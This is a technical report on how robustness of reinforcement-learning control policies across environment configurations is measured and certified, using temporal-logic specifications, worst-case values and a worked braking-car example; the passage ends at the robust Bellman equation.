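# Robustness of learned policies across environment configurations: how it is valued and used to certify safety

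## Policies, environment configurations and safety specifications

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts to earn more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Engineers usually train policies for walking robots, drones and cars in a simulator, because a half-trained policy crashes often. The real machine then works under different conditions. The road may be wetter than the simulated one, the payload heavier, or the steering slower to respond. Robustness across environment configurations is the extent to which a policy still performs well, and above all still meets its safety requirements, when these conditions change.

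How robust a policy appears depends on the measure and the conditions considered. An engineer can measure the policy's worst result, its average result, or the range of conditions in which it does not fail, and these measures can lead to different conclusions. Only some of them can support a certificate, which is a proved or statistically bounded statement that the policy meets a stated requirement. All of them need a model of an environment that can vary and a requirement precise enough to check.

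### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. For a car, the state might include position and speed, and an action might be a setting of the pedals and steering wheel. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

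*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the interaction between learner and environment as a loop in discrete time steps. At each step, the learner observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. In most current work, a neural network computes this mapping, and its weights are the policy parameters, θ. Training changes θ. After training, θ stays fixed, and the safety question is whether the resulting policy, π_θ, is safe.

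One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. It ends after a set number of steps, the horizon, or at an event such as arrival or a crash. The sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when there is no horizon. Because the starting state and the transitions are random, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The ordinary value function V(s) is the expected return from starting state s. It satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Averaging V over the starting states gives the policy's expected return J, and standard training seeks the θ that maximizes J.

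The ordinary value function is defined over states in a fixed environment. Assessing robustness requires a function that evaluates a fixed policy across different environments.

### From one environment to a family

An MDP has a single set of transition probabilities, and so only one value each for friction, mass and delay. To represent other values, we let the transition probabilities and, where necessary, the distribution of starting states depend on a configuration ω, which lists the values of these quantities. Each ω defines an ordinary MDP, and the set Ω of all configurations under consideration defines a family of MDPs.

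*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gives an early formal account of environment configurations, in which a "context" selects one MDP from a collection that shares states and actions. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location or device. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same structure to self-driving cars. The road surface changes the transitions, the place changes the starting state, weather and light change what the sensors register, and the destination changes the reward. It makes sense for a safety study to vary less, since results on different roads would be hard to compare if the requirement changed with the road. For instance, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot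 Generalization* (2025) varies gravity and friction but keeps one reward function.

A configuration holds for a whole episode. Kirk and colleagues include this in their definition by giving zero probability to any transition that would change the context midway. Wind gusts that vary randomly at each step are therefore part of the transition probabilities, while a steady wind that lasts the whole flight is part of ω. A drone experiment in Kim and Sreenath's *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) includes both kinds of variation. The mass of a hanging payload and the length of its cable stay constant during a flight, while random forces and torques disturb the drone at each step. The expected return in one configuration averages over the gusts but not over ω.

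One could also store ω in the state without any formal loss, but Hallak and colleagues prefer separate models because the enlarged state space splits into parts with no transitions between them.

It must also be clear whether the policy receives ω as an input. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), the policy does, mapping a context and a state to an action. This is often impossible on a real machine, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a context available in simulation will normally be hidden after deployment. A policy with memory can partly compensate by inferring ω from the first moments of an episode. Such a policy still has one fixed θ, so it has one value in each configuration.

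### What training in one configuration leaves open

If training uses only the nominal configuration ω₀, the objective contains only returns from ω₀. Two policies with equal returns there can behave quite differently in other configurations, and nothing in training favours the one that stays safe. Testing only in ω₀ doesn't help either. Kirk and colleagues criticise much of the field for testing in the training configuration on its standard benchmarks, and they cite a series of results in which trained policies did badly on slightly altered versions of the same task.

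*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated task named CarRun. A small four-wheeled car has to drive down an avenue between two safety boundaries while staying under a speed limit. The car can cross a boundary without a collision, and the simulation records the breach. The configuration consists of a turn multiplier, which scales the effect of each steering command, and a speed multiplier, which scales the effect of each command to accelerate. The multipliers represent faults in the actuators, the parts that turn commands into motion. Engineers can rarely measure these faults exactly before deployment.

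With the nominal multipliers, every trajectory that Zhang and colleagues plot stays between the boundaries. When they change both multipliers and run the same policy, with θ unchanged, the car moves erratically and leaves the avenue in at least one trajectory. This happens even though the policy was trained with a standard algorithm that had been modified to make policies more robust. The example shows only that some configuration breaks the policy. Zhang and colleagues use a search procedure to investigate how small a change is enough to break it.

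Kim and Sreenath measured how far performance can fall. In a simulated two-legged walker, they scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from half to one and a half times the nominal value. Policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, kept their returns when the parameters were near their nominal values, but the returns collapsed further out. In the drone task, training conditions included payloads of up to 0.25 kg on cables of up to 0.5 m. The test used 0.5 kg on 1 m, with random disturbances up to twice as large as in training. The PPO policy crashed in 40% of test episodes, and its average tracking error in the flights it completed was 18.2 cm, against 7.5 cm under training conditions. Since the disturbances grew together with the payload, the crashes may not be due to the payload alone. A policy trained with randomly varied physical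 parameters crashed in 12% of episodes, which is still far from safe.

Physical parameters of this kind are common in other systems. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a lunar lander with variable wind, turbulence and gravity, a water tank with variable inflow and outflow, and a cruise control with variable car mass and variable limits on how sharply the vehicle ahead can speed up or brake.

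### Rewards and specifications

A high return does not show that a policy is safe, even in the configuration where it was trained. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step at full speed inside its lane, less at lower speeds, and nothing outside the lane. Over a 100-step episode, a fast policy that leaves the lane for two steps scores 98, while a slower one that stays inside and earns 0.9 per step scores 90. The unsafe policy ranks first because the return is a sum, so rewards from good steps can outweigh the loss from bad ones. A designer can add a penalty for leaving the lane, but the ranking then depends on the size of the penalty, which the designer has to guess.

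One remedy is to keep safety out of the reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe the constrained MDP, which has separate cost functions, each with its own limit. Some limits apply to a total, such as the battery energy an electric car can use before it reaches the next charging station, and others apply at every step. Neither kind of limit easily expresses a requirement about timing or order. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a requirement to stop within three seconds, which a reward cannot directly encode.

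A safety specification is a precise statement of what must or must not happen in an episode. Many researchers write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL). Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* presents STL as a language for checking simulations of electronic circuits, where the signals are voltages that change over time. A signal is a function from time to numbers, so a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle are also signals.

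The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison that is true or false at each moment, such as gap ≥ 6 or |v| < 20. Predicates combine through "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Temporal operators then extend a formula φ over an interval of time:

| Formula | Meaning | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| □[a,b] φ (always) | φ holds at every moment from a to b | □[0,10] (gap ≥ 6): for ten seconds the gap never falls below 6 m |
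| ◇[a,b] φ (eventually) | φ holds at some moment from a to b | ◇[0,3] (v ≤ 0): the car comes to a stop within three seconds |
| φ U[a,b] ψ (until) | ψ becomes true at some moment from a to b, and φ holds up to then | (v ≤ 5) U[0,60] (gate open): the car creeps until the gate opens, within a minute |

Until is the basic operator, and the other two are defined from it. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens, or ¬◇¬φ. An operator without an interval covers the whole signal, as stated in *STLCG++* (2025), a paper on computing with STL formulas. That paper counts intervals in time steps, whereas Maler and Ničković use continuous time, so a 3 in a formula may not mean three seconds.

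The requirement in CarRun is □(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂), where y is the car's sideways position, v is its speed, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits. Nested operators can express more. One of Maler and Ničković's examples requires that a signal x always satisfy |x| < 6 and that, whenever a trigger fires, |x| drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The condition after the trigger is written ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1). The order of the operators matters. If they were swapped, giving □[0,300] ◇[0,600] (|x| < 1), a single brief dip below 1 at 400 time units after the trigger would satisfy the formula, even if |x| were well above 1 the rest of the time.

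An STL formula is true or false of a single trajectory. It also has a numerical version, a signed margin that measures by how much the trajectory meets or misses the requirement. A policy in a random environment produces many trajectories, so a claim that the policy meets its specification in configuration ω has to state whether all of them satisfy the formula or only a sufficient share do.

### One set of symbols

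Papers on this subject use different names for the same objects. Zhang and colleagues treat a configuration as a "deviation" δ from the nominal system. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) studies a drone that must reach a target zone in varying wind, and calls each setting of the environment a "valuation" θ. Its J(π, θ) is the value of policy π in environment θ. Kim and Sreenath use θ for the policy's own parameters, so a reader who knows their notation will easily mistake θ for those parameters here.

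| Work | Name and symbol of the configuration | Symbol of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hallak and colleagues | context c | μ |
| Kirk and colleagues | context c | π |
| Zhang and colleagues | deviation δ | π |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | valuation θ | π |
| Kim and Sreenath | dynamics parameters ω | π_θ |

From here on, this report uses the convention in the last row. The policy's parameters are θ, the configuration is ω, the set of configurations is Ω, and J(θ, ω) is the value of the policy in that configuration. J may be an expected return, a probability of meeting the specification or a margin in metres, so its unit always needs stating. The word "robustness" is also ambiguous, because the STL literature uses it for the margin of a single trajectory. Calling that quantity the "signed margin" avoids the ambiguity.

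### A car that brakes before an obstacle

A small example, simple enough to compute by hand, illustrates these definitions. A car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can once the obstacle is d metres away. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed. The policy has one parameter, θ = d, and the configuration has one component, ω = a, the greatest deceleration the road allows, in m/s². Braking starts immediately, deceleration is constant and nothing is random, so each configuration yields exactly one trajectory.

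The specification is □(gap > 0). A car at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/(2a) = 200/a. The gap shrinks until the car stands still, so its smallest value is the final one, and the margin is

J(d, a) = d − 200/a metres.

For a policy that brakes at d = 60:

| Road | a (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Stopping time (s) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
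| Dry | 8 | 25 | 2.5 | +35 |
| Wet | 4 | 50 | 5 | +10 |
| Ice | 2 | 100 | 10 | −40 |

The value −40 is computed as if the car could cross the obstacle, like the boundaries in CarRun, and come to rest 40 m beyond it on ice. If the obstacle were solid, the car would hit it at about 12.6 m/s, since √(20² − 2 · 2 · 60) = √160 ≈ 12.6. Whether the policy passes also depends on the specification. If the car had to stop within three seconds of braking, ◇[0,3] (v ≤ 0), the same policy would pass on the dry road but fail on the wet one, where the car stops 10 m short of the obstacle but takes five seconds.

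The formula also shows why training in a single configuration is a problem. Suppose a policy is trained only on the dry road, with a reward that grows the closer the car stops to the obstacle and a heavy penalty for hitting it. Training pushes d down towards 25. A policy that settles at d = 26 stops safely in every dry episode, with 1 m to spare, and gets a higher reward than the policy with d = 60. With d = 26, however, the margin is −24 m on the wet road and −74 m on ice.

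## What the value of a policy in one configuration measures

The braking margin d − 200/a depends on a policy parameter and on a road. The same structure holds in general. Let g be a rule that gives every trajectory a numerical score. Running policy π_θ in configuration ω produces a random trajectory τ, and the value of the policy in that configuration is its expected score:

J(θ, ω) = E[g(τ)], where τ comes from running π_θ in ω.

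A change in θ or ω makes some trajectories more likely and others less so, while g stays the same.

Holding ω at the nominal ω₀ leaves a function of θ, which is the ordinary training objective when g is the return. Holding θ fixed leaves a function of ω, which is the policy's robustness value function when g measures how well the trajectory meets a safety specification. For the car that brakes at 60 m, this function is 60 − 200/a, which crosses zero at a ≈ 3.3 m/s². Schnitzer and colleagues plot such curves for their drone, using the probability of completing the task as the value. The drone can safely take a short route between obstacles in light wind, but a detour through a less cluttered area keeps completion likely in both light and strong wind.

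### Return, probability and margin

The score g can be the return or the signed margin. If g is 1 for a trajectory that meets the specification and 0 otherwise, J is the probability that the policy meets the specification.

A little randomness in the braking example separates the three. Suppose that the brakes engage one second late in 10% of episodes, so that the car travels another 20 m at full speed. An episode earns 100 points minus the final gap in metres if the car stops short of the obstacle, and −50 points if it does not. For the policy that brakes at 60 m:

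| Road | Expected return (points) | Probability of stopping short | Expected margin (m) | Lowest margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 67 | 1 | +33 | +15 |
| Wet | 76 | 0.9 | +8 | −10 |
| Ice | −50 | 0 | −42 | −60 |

The return is higher on the wet road than on the dry one, although one wet episode in ten ends in a collision. The expected margin on the wet road is also positive, because the nine good stops outweigh the collision. A positive expected margin therefore does not show that the policy is safe, even in a single configuration.

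The lowest margin determines whether a policy meets what Zhang and colleagues call strict satisfaction, which requires a non-negative margin on every trajectory that can occur. The policy fails this requirement on the wet road, however rare the late braking is. Strict satisfaction is the strongest of these requirements, but it can be impossible to meet when disturbances have no upper limit, since a strong enough gust will overturn any drone. The natural substitute is then to require a non-negative margin with at least a given probability, such as 0.999.

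Probability ignores how badly a policy fails. On ice, braking at 60 m and braking at 90 m both have probability 0 of stopping in time, though the second policy comes 30 m closer to doing so. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compare probability and expected margin as training objectives in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. When no policy can meet the specification, every policy has probability 0, so an algorithm that maximises probability may return any of them. Maximising the expected margin yields the policy that comes closest on average. In their simulations of a navigating robot, training on the margin sometimes did better on both measures when training episodes were few. The expected margin is therefore a good training objective, but a safety claim still needs the probability or the lowest margin.

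### High returns from unsafe policies

The scoring rule above can give an unsafe policy the highest expected return. On the wet road, a policy that brakes at 51 m stops 1 m short of the obstacle in 90% of episodes and hits it in the other 10%, when the brakes engage late. Its expected return is 84.1. A policy that brakes at 71 m never collides, but its expected return is only 81. Raising the collision penalty from 50 to 100 points is enough to make the safe policy score higher. But if the brakes engage late in only 1% of episodes, the penalty has to exceed about 1,880 points. The right penalty therefore depends on transition probabilities that the designer usually does not know.

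Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty applies to discounted rewards in general. Their proof uses the requirement to reach a goal eventually, and they note that it adapts easily to the requirement to stay safe forever. In their example, whatever rewards and discount factor the designer picks, there are transition probabilities for which a policy with the highest return does not have the highest probability of meeting the requirement. This remains true even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

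Discounting gives late events little weight, so a policy can have a higher expected return than another and still be less likely to stay safe forever. If each safe step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A policy that fails at the first step with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever has an expected return of 90 and a 0.9 probability of permanent safety. A policy that fails with probability 0.0001 at every step has an expected return of about 99, but its probability of permanent safety is 0 because it is certain to fail eventually.

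The standard cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, shows a simpler kind of mismatch. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) requires the pole to stay within 12° of vertical and the cart within 0.1 of the centre of the track. The usual reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is balanced, up to 200. A policy that keeps the pole upright while the cart drifts to 0.5 would collect all 200 points but violate the specification. The paper's controller, which maximises the margin by which the specification is met, also scored 200.

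### Computing the signed margin

The margin of a signal temporal logic formula comes from the margins of its parts. Write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of formula φ at time t:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ c | f(t) − c |
| f ≤ c | c − f(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the lowest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
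| ◇[a,b] φ | the highest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′; the margin is the highest of these numbers |

"Always" takes the lowest value because one bad moment breaks the requirement, and "eventually" takes the highest because one good moment is enough.

For a calculation by hand, take the car that brakes at 60 m on the wet road, with no delay:

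| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 60 | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Let the specification be □[0,5] (gap ≥ 6) ∧ ◇[0,3] (v ≤ 10). The car must keep a gap of at least 6 m for five seconds and slow to 10 m/s within the first three. The lowest gap is 10 m, so the first part has margin 10 − 6 = 4. For the second part, 10 − v takes the values −10, −6, −2 and 2 over the first three seconds, and the margin is the highest of these, 2. The margin of the whole formula is the smaller of the two margins, which is 2.

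That 2 is in metres per second, while the 4 it was compared with is in metres. If speed is in kilometres per hour, the second part has margin 36 − 28.8 = 7.2, and the margin of the formula doubles to 4 for the same trajectory, with a different requirement now determining it. A change of units preserves only the sign of the margin, so anyone who compares margins between policies or configurations has to fix the units first, preferably by dividing each part by a meaningful scale. The margin in Kapoor and colleagues' cart-pole task can never exceed 0.1, however well the policy balances the pole, because the limit on the cart's position caps it.

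Papers also differ slightly on whether a margin of 0 meets the specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) counts a specification as met exactly when the margin is at least 0. But under a strict requirement such as gap > 0, a car that comes to rest against the obstacle has margin 0 and still violates the requirement. Requiring a margin above 0 for a certificate avoids the problem.

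The size of the margin measures how far the signal could shift before the verdict changes. Jones and colleagues compare two robot paths that both satisfy a requirement to visit certain regions. The path through the middle of the regions has a margin of 0.3, and the one that barely clips a region has a margin of 0.05. A shift in the signal is different from a change in the configuration. On the wet road, the braking car has 10 m to spare, but a fall in deceleration from 4 to 3.3 m/s² uses all of it.

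The 2 m/s margin also leaves out timing. In the calculation above, the car slows to 10 m/s after 2.5 seconds, half a second before the deadline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, call such slack temporal robustness, while the usual margin measures spatial robustness. One of their training objectives combines the two by maximising the lowest spatial margin over all time shifts up to a limit.

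### Three meanings of "robustness value"

"Robustness value" has no settled meaning. Zhang et al. and Kapoor et al. use it for the signed margin of one trajectory, which is +10 m for the car on the wet road.

The term could equally refer to a fixed policy's value across configurations, the robustness value function J(θ, ·). For the same car, this is the whole curve 60 − 200/a. Both meanings apply when an engineer checks a controller by searching a space of environment parameters for the trajectory with the lowest margin.

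The value of a policy in one configuration is different from the value function of a robust Markov decision process, which readers from robust control may have in mind. A robust process allows a range of transition probabilities instead of fixing them. Its value at a state is the best return that any policy can guarantee under the least favourable transition probabilities allowed, and it satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation. This value is a property of the decision problem, not of a particular policy. Suppose the only available policies brake at 60 m and at 105 m, and the road may be dry, wet or icy. Their lowest margins are −40 m and +5 m, so the best guaranteed margin is +5 m, which is no evidence about the policy that brakes at 60 m.

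### Configurations that the designer can choose

So far the designer has had no control over ω, but in other work the designer chooses it. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) introduced a model in which some environment parameters can be adjusted, within limits, to improve the learner's performance. Its algorithm improves the policy and the configuration together. The goal is to find the pair (θ, ω) with the highest J(θ, ω), in the notation used both here and in *Exploiting Environment Configurability in Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2020).

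In Metelli's example, a driver can tune a car's settings but not the physics of tyre and road. The limits on ω are essential. Without them, the designer could set the transition probabilities freely. If the reward also depended only on the state, the best environment would carry the learner to the most rewarding state whatever its policy, so every policy would be optimal.

Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Change the World*, let the learner change the environment, subject to a penalty. For example, a robot might lay stepping stones before crossing a fast river. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops further algorithms for configurable processes.

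An engineer who is uncertain about the road looks for the lowest value of J over ω, while a designer who can choose ω looks for the highest. Over the three roads, joint optimisation would select the dry one and give +35 m for the policy that brakes at 60 m. That value is correct if the designer can keep the road dry, but otherwise it is useless as a safety claim. Real systems often mix the two cases; for example, a manufacturer chooses the tyres but not the weather. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a designer sets part of the environment and a random context determines the rest.

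### Whether the value changes smoothly

When an engineer tests a policy at a few configurations, whether nearby configurations give similar values depends on the choice of J. For the braking car, the margin 60 − 200/a is continuous, but its slope is 200/a², so losing 0.1 m/s² of deceleration reduces the margin by about 0.3 m on the dry road and about 5 m on ice. If J is instead the probability of meeting the specification, with no random delay, it is 0 up to a = 10/3 and jumps to 1 just above it.

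For the discounted return there is an exact formula. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, r the vector of expected rewards and I the identity matrix, then the values of all states are

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Lu and colleagues use this formula to approximate the effect of a small change x in P as γ(I − γP)⁻¹ x V. The return therefore varies smoothly with the transition probabilities, but it varies smoothly with ω only if those probabilities do. Contact can make them change abruptly, since a robot's foot may clear a 10 cm step and catch on an 11 cm one.

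A policy's value can change smoothly across configurations and still change quickly. Suppose that an estimated model gives every event at the next step a probability within δ of the true one, and that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. In *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting error in any policy's value by γδV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max = r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it rules out almost no errors. Other bounds, such as those in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024), assume a limit on how fast the environment and the policy can change.

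### Specifications that are not robust

For a requirement with no time limit, an arbitrarily small change in transition probabilities can make a policy's value jump. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly optimal in the true environment. Discounted return is robust in this sense, but they prove that "never enter an unsafe state" is not, using an example with a few states adapted from earlier work.

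A robot on a ledge can illustrate it. The robot must never fall. At each step it can stand still or jump towards safe ground. In the true environment, standing is perfectly safe and every jump ends in a fall. The estimated model is wrong by a tiny amount δ:

| | True environment | Estimated model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling during one step of standing | 0 | δ |
| Chance that a jump reaches safe ground | 0 | δ |
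| Probability of never falling if the robot stands forever | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of never falling if the robot jumps at once | 0 | δ |

In the estimated model, a robot that stands forever survives n steps with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. Jumping at once meets the specification with probability δ, which is tiny but the best available, so the optimal policy in the model is to jump. In the true environment, that policy meets the specification with probability 0. A smaller δ does not help, because jumping remains optimal in the model for every δ above 0.

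In this case, an engineer who read the jumping policy's value off the model would find δ and would be unlikely to certify it. The opposite error is more dangerous for certification. Suppose the robot does slip with probability δ per step, but the data contain no slips, so the estimated model has none either. In that model, standing forever has a value of 1, although its true value is 0. With δ = 0.00001, a sample of 10,000 steps contains no slip about 90% of the time. Alur and colleagues use the same difficulty to prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee, with high confidence, a limit on the number of policies it outputs that are far from optimal for safety, if that limit may depend only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy and confidence.

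The jump requires an event that is possible in one model and impossible in the other. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that the value is continuous when both models allow exactly the same transitions and only the probabilities differ. The result covers a broad class of specifications over infinite time, including safety. Schnitzer and colleagues make a similar assumption for their family of environments, and *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does so for long-run average rewards. Chatterjee defends the assumption by arguing that engineers typically know which changes of state are possible and lack only the precise probabilities. This is plausible for a designed component with documented failure modes, but less so for a learned policy on a physical machine, where the purpose of the safety study may be to find unforeseen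 failures.

Even when the assumption holds, the value can be very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Suppose that at each step the robot falls with probability 0.000001, reaches permanent safety with probability 0.000009, and otherwise stays where it is. It ends up safe with probability 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by 0.000008 and lowers the value to 0.1.

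A finite horizon removes much of this sensitivity, since small errors have less time to accumulate. If an estimated model is accurate to within δ at each step, in the sense used for the bound on returns, the probability of meeting a requirement over H steps is accurate to within Hδ. A robot that slips with probability 0.00001 per step stays on the ledge for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, so a model without slips is off by 0.01. Signal temporal logic formulas have a finite horizon if all their operators have time limits. Jones and colleagues define a formula's horizon length as the number of samples needed to decide it.

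Discounting has a similar effect because it is equivalent to ending the episode after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the average episode lasts 100 steps, and the slipping robot falls before the end in only about 0.1% of episodes.

Both remedies weaken the requirement. The robot that stays up for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99 has about a 0.37 probability of staying up for 100,000 steps. If a machine runs for months, a probability computed over 1,000 steps covers only a small part of the time it has to be safe. A time limit does not weaken the requirement for the braking car, because its episode ends when it stops, at most ten seconds after it begins braking on any of the three roads.

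## The worst-case value

The robustness value function of a fixed policy gives one number for each configuration. The most cautious way to reduce it to a single number is to keep only the lowest:

W(θ) = min J(θ, ω) over all ω in Ω.

This is the worst-case value, and it has the same unit as J. For the car that brakes at 60 m, the worst-case margin over dry road, wet road and ice is −40 m. If Ω leaves out ice, the margin is +10 m. A worst-case value therefore means little unless Ω is stated with it.

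### From a minimum to a guarantee

Let J(θ, ω) be the lowest margin of any trajectory that the policy can produce in ω. The worst-case value W(θ) is the minimum of J(θ, ω) over Ω, so if W(θ) is not negative, no trajectory in any configuration in Ω has a negative margin. This certifies that the policy meets the specification throughout Ω. (For a strict requirement such as gap > 0, W(θ) has to be positive.) The argument holds however the policy was trained and requires no probability distribution over Ω. A car that brakes at 101 m has a worst-case margin of +1 m over the three roads, so it stops short of the obstacle on all of them.

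The argument has three premises, and each can fail in practice.

The lower bound from worst-case training is guaranteed only if Ω contains the true configuration, as Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) state in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*. On a road with a = 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop, so the policy that brakes at 101 m overshoots by 99 m. A calculation restricted to a ≥ 2 m/s² would not reveal this overshoot.

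The minimum must also be the true minimum across all configurations. Testing selected configurations gives the lowest value among those tested, which is never below the true minimum, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. For a car that brakes at 70 m, tests at a = 8, 4 and 3 give margins of +45, +20 and about +3 m, but the margin at a = 2 is −30 m. In the braking formula, the margin always rises with a, so checking the most slippery road is enough. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, which might cope with light and heavy payloads but fail with one in between.

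Finally, J must cover every trajectory. In the earlier example with late brakes, a car that brakes at 112 m has a worst-case expected margin of +10 m, yet one icy episode in ten ends 8 m beyond the obstacle. Most work on robust reinforcement learning uses an expected return, so it takes the worst case over configurations but averages over trajectories. If J is the probability of meeting the specification, the argument still gives a valid but weaker certificate that the policy succeeds with probability at least W(θ) in every configuration in Ω.

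### Choosing a policy by its worst case

The max-min problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max over θ of min over ω of J(θ, ω).

For the braking margin the answer is trivial, since the car should brake as early as possible. A reward for stopping close to the obstacle makes the problem more realistic. Take the earlier scoring rule, 100 points minus the final gap in metres if the car stops short and −50 points otherwise, with brakes that always engage on time:

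| Braking distance (m) | Dry | Wet | Ice | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 99 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 60 | 65 | 90 | −50 | −50 |
| 101 | 24 | 49 | 99 | 24 |
| 120 | 5 | 30 | 80 | 5 |

A car that brakes just over 100 m away gets the best worst-case score, close to 25 points. A driver who knew the road in advance could score almost 100 on any of the three, so most of the loss comes from having to choose before knowing ω. The textbook chapter *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of the same effect in robots, where a policy trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe everywhere and so behave cautiously even on the nominal machine.

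A policy can also be made robust while giving up little reward in the nominal environment. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a learner can collect a reward of 1 at once or follow a long chain of states to a reward of 1.01. In the nominal environment, every transition along the chain succeeds, so following the chain is optimal. If each of 100 transitions succeeds with probability 0.99, the chain is worth only 1.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The max-min policy takes the immediate reward, which gives up 0.01 in the nominal environment.

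A high worst-case return does not guarantee safety either. If the braking example also includes the road with a = 1, a car that stops on that road has to brake more than 200 m from the obstacle. The same policy leaves a gap of over 175 m on the dry road and scores below −75 there. A crash loses only 50 points, so the max-min policy under this score hits the obstacle on the worst road. This cannot happen when J is the margin, but if Ω contains a configuration in which no policy can succeed, every policy has a failing worst-case margin.

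The worst configuration also depends on the policy. In the table, it is ice for the car that brakes at 60 m and the dry road for the car that brakes at 101 m. A training algorithm therefore has to find the worst configuration again as θ changes, and W(θ) can have kinks where the worst configuration switches. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a gradient that accounts for this and point out that an earlier derivation was wrong because it ignored it. They prove that their method reaches the policy with the best worst-case value when the environment has finitely many states and θ lists the action probabilities directly, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

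### The robust Bellman equation

With three roads, one can compute J for each and take the lowest. When Ω is infinite, researchers often use a recursion instead. In a robust Markov decision process, each configuration has one table of transition probabilities, and 𝒫 is the set of these tables. By convention, an imaginary opponent called nature or the adversary picks the table that is worst for the policy.

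To derive the recursion for a fixed policy π, let V_t(s) be the lowest expected return that the adversary can force from state s at step t onwards. After the last step nothing remains to be earned, so V is 0. At any earlier step, the return consists of the reward now and the return from the next state s′. The transition probabilities at the current step determine how likely each s′ is, and those at later steps determine how much each s′ is worth. If the adversary can choose the two separately, its best plan is to make every later state as bad as possible, which gives V_{t+1}, and then to shift probability now towards the states where V_{t+1} is lowest. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

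V_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) ].

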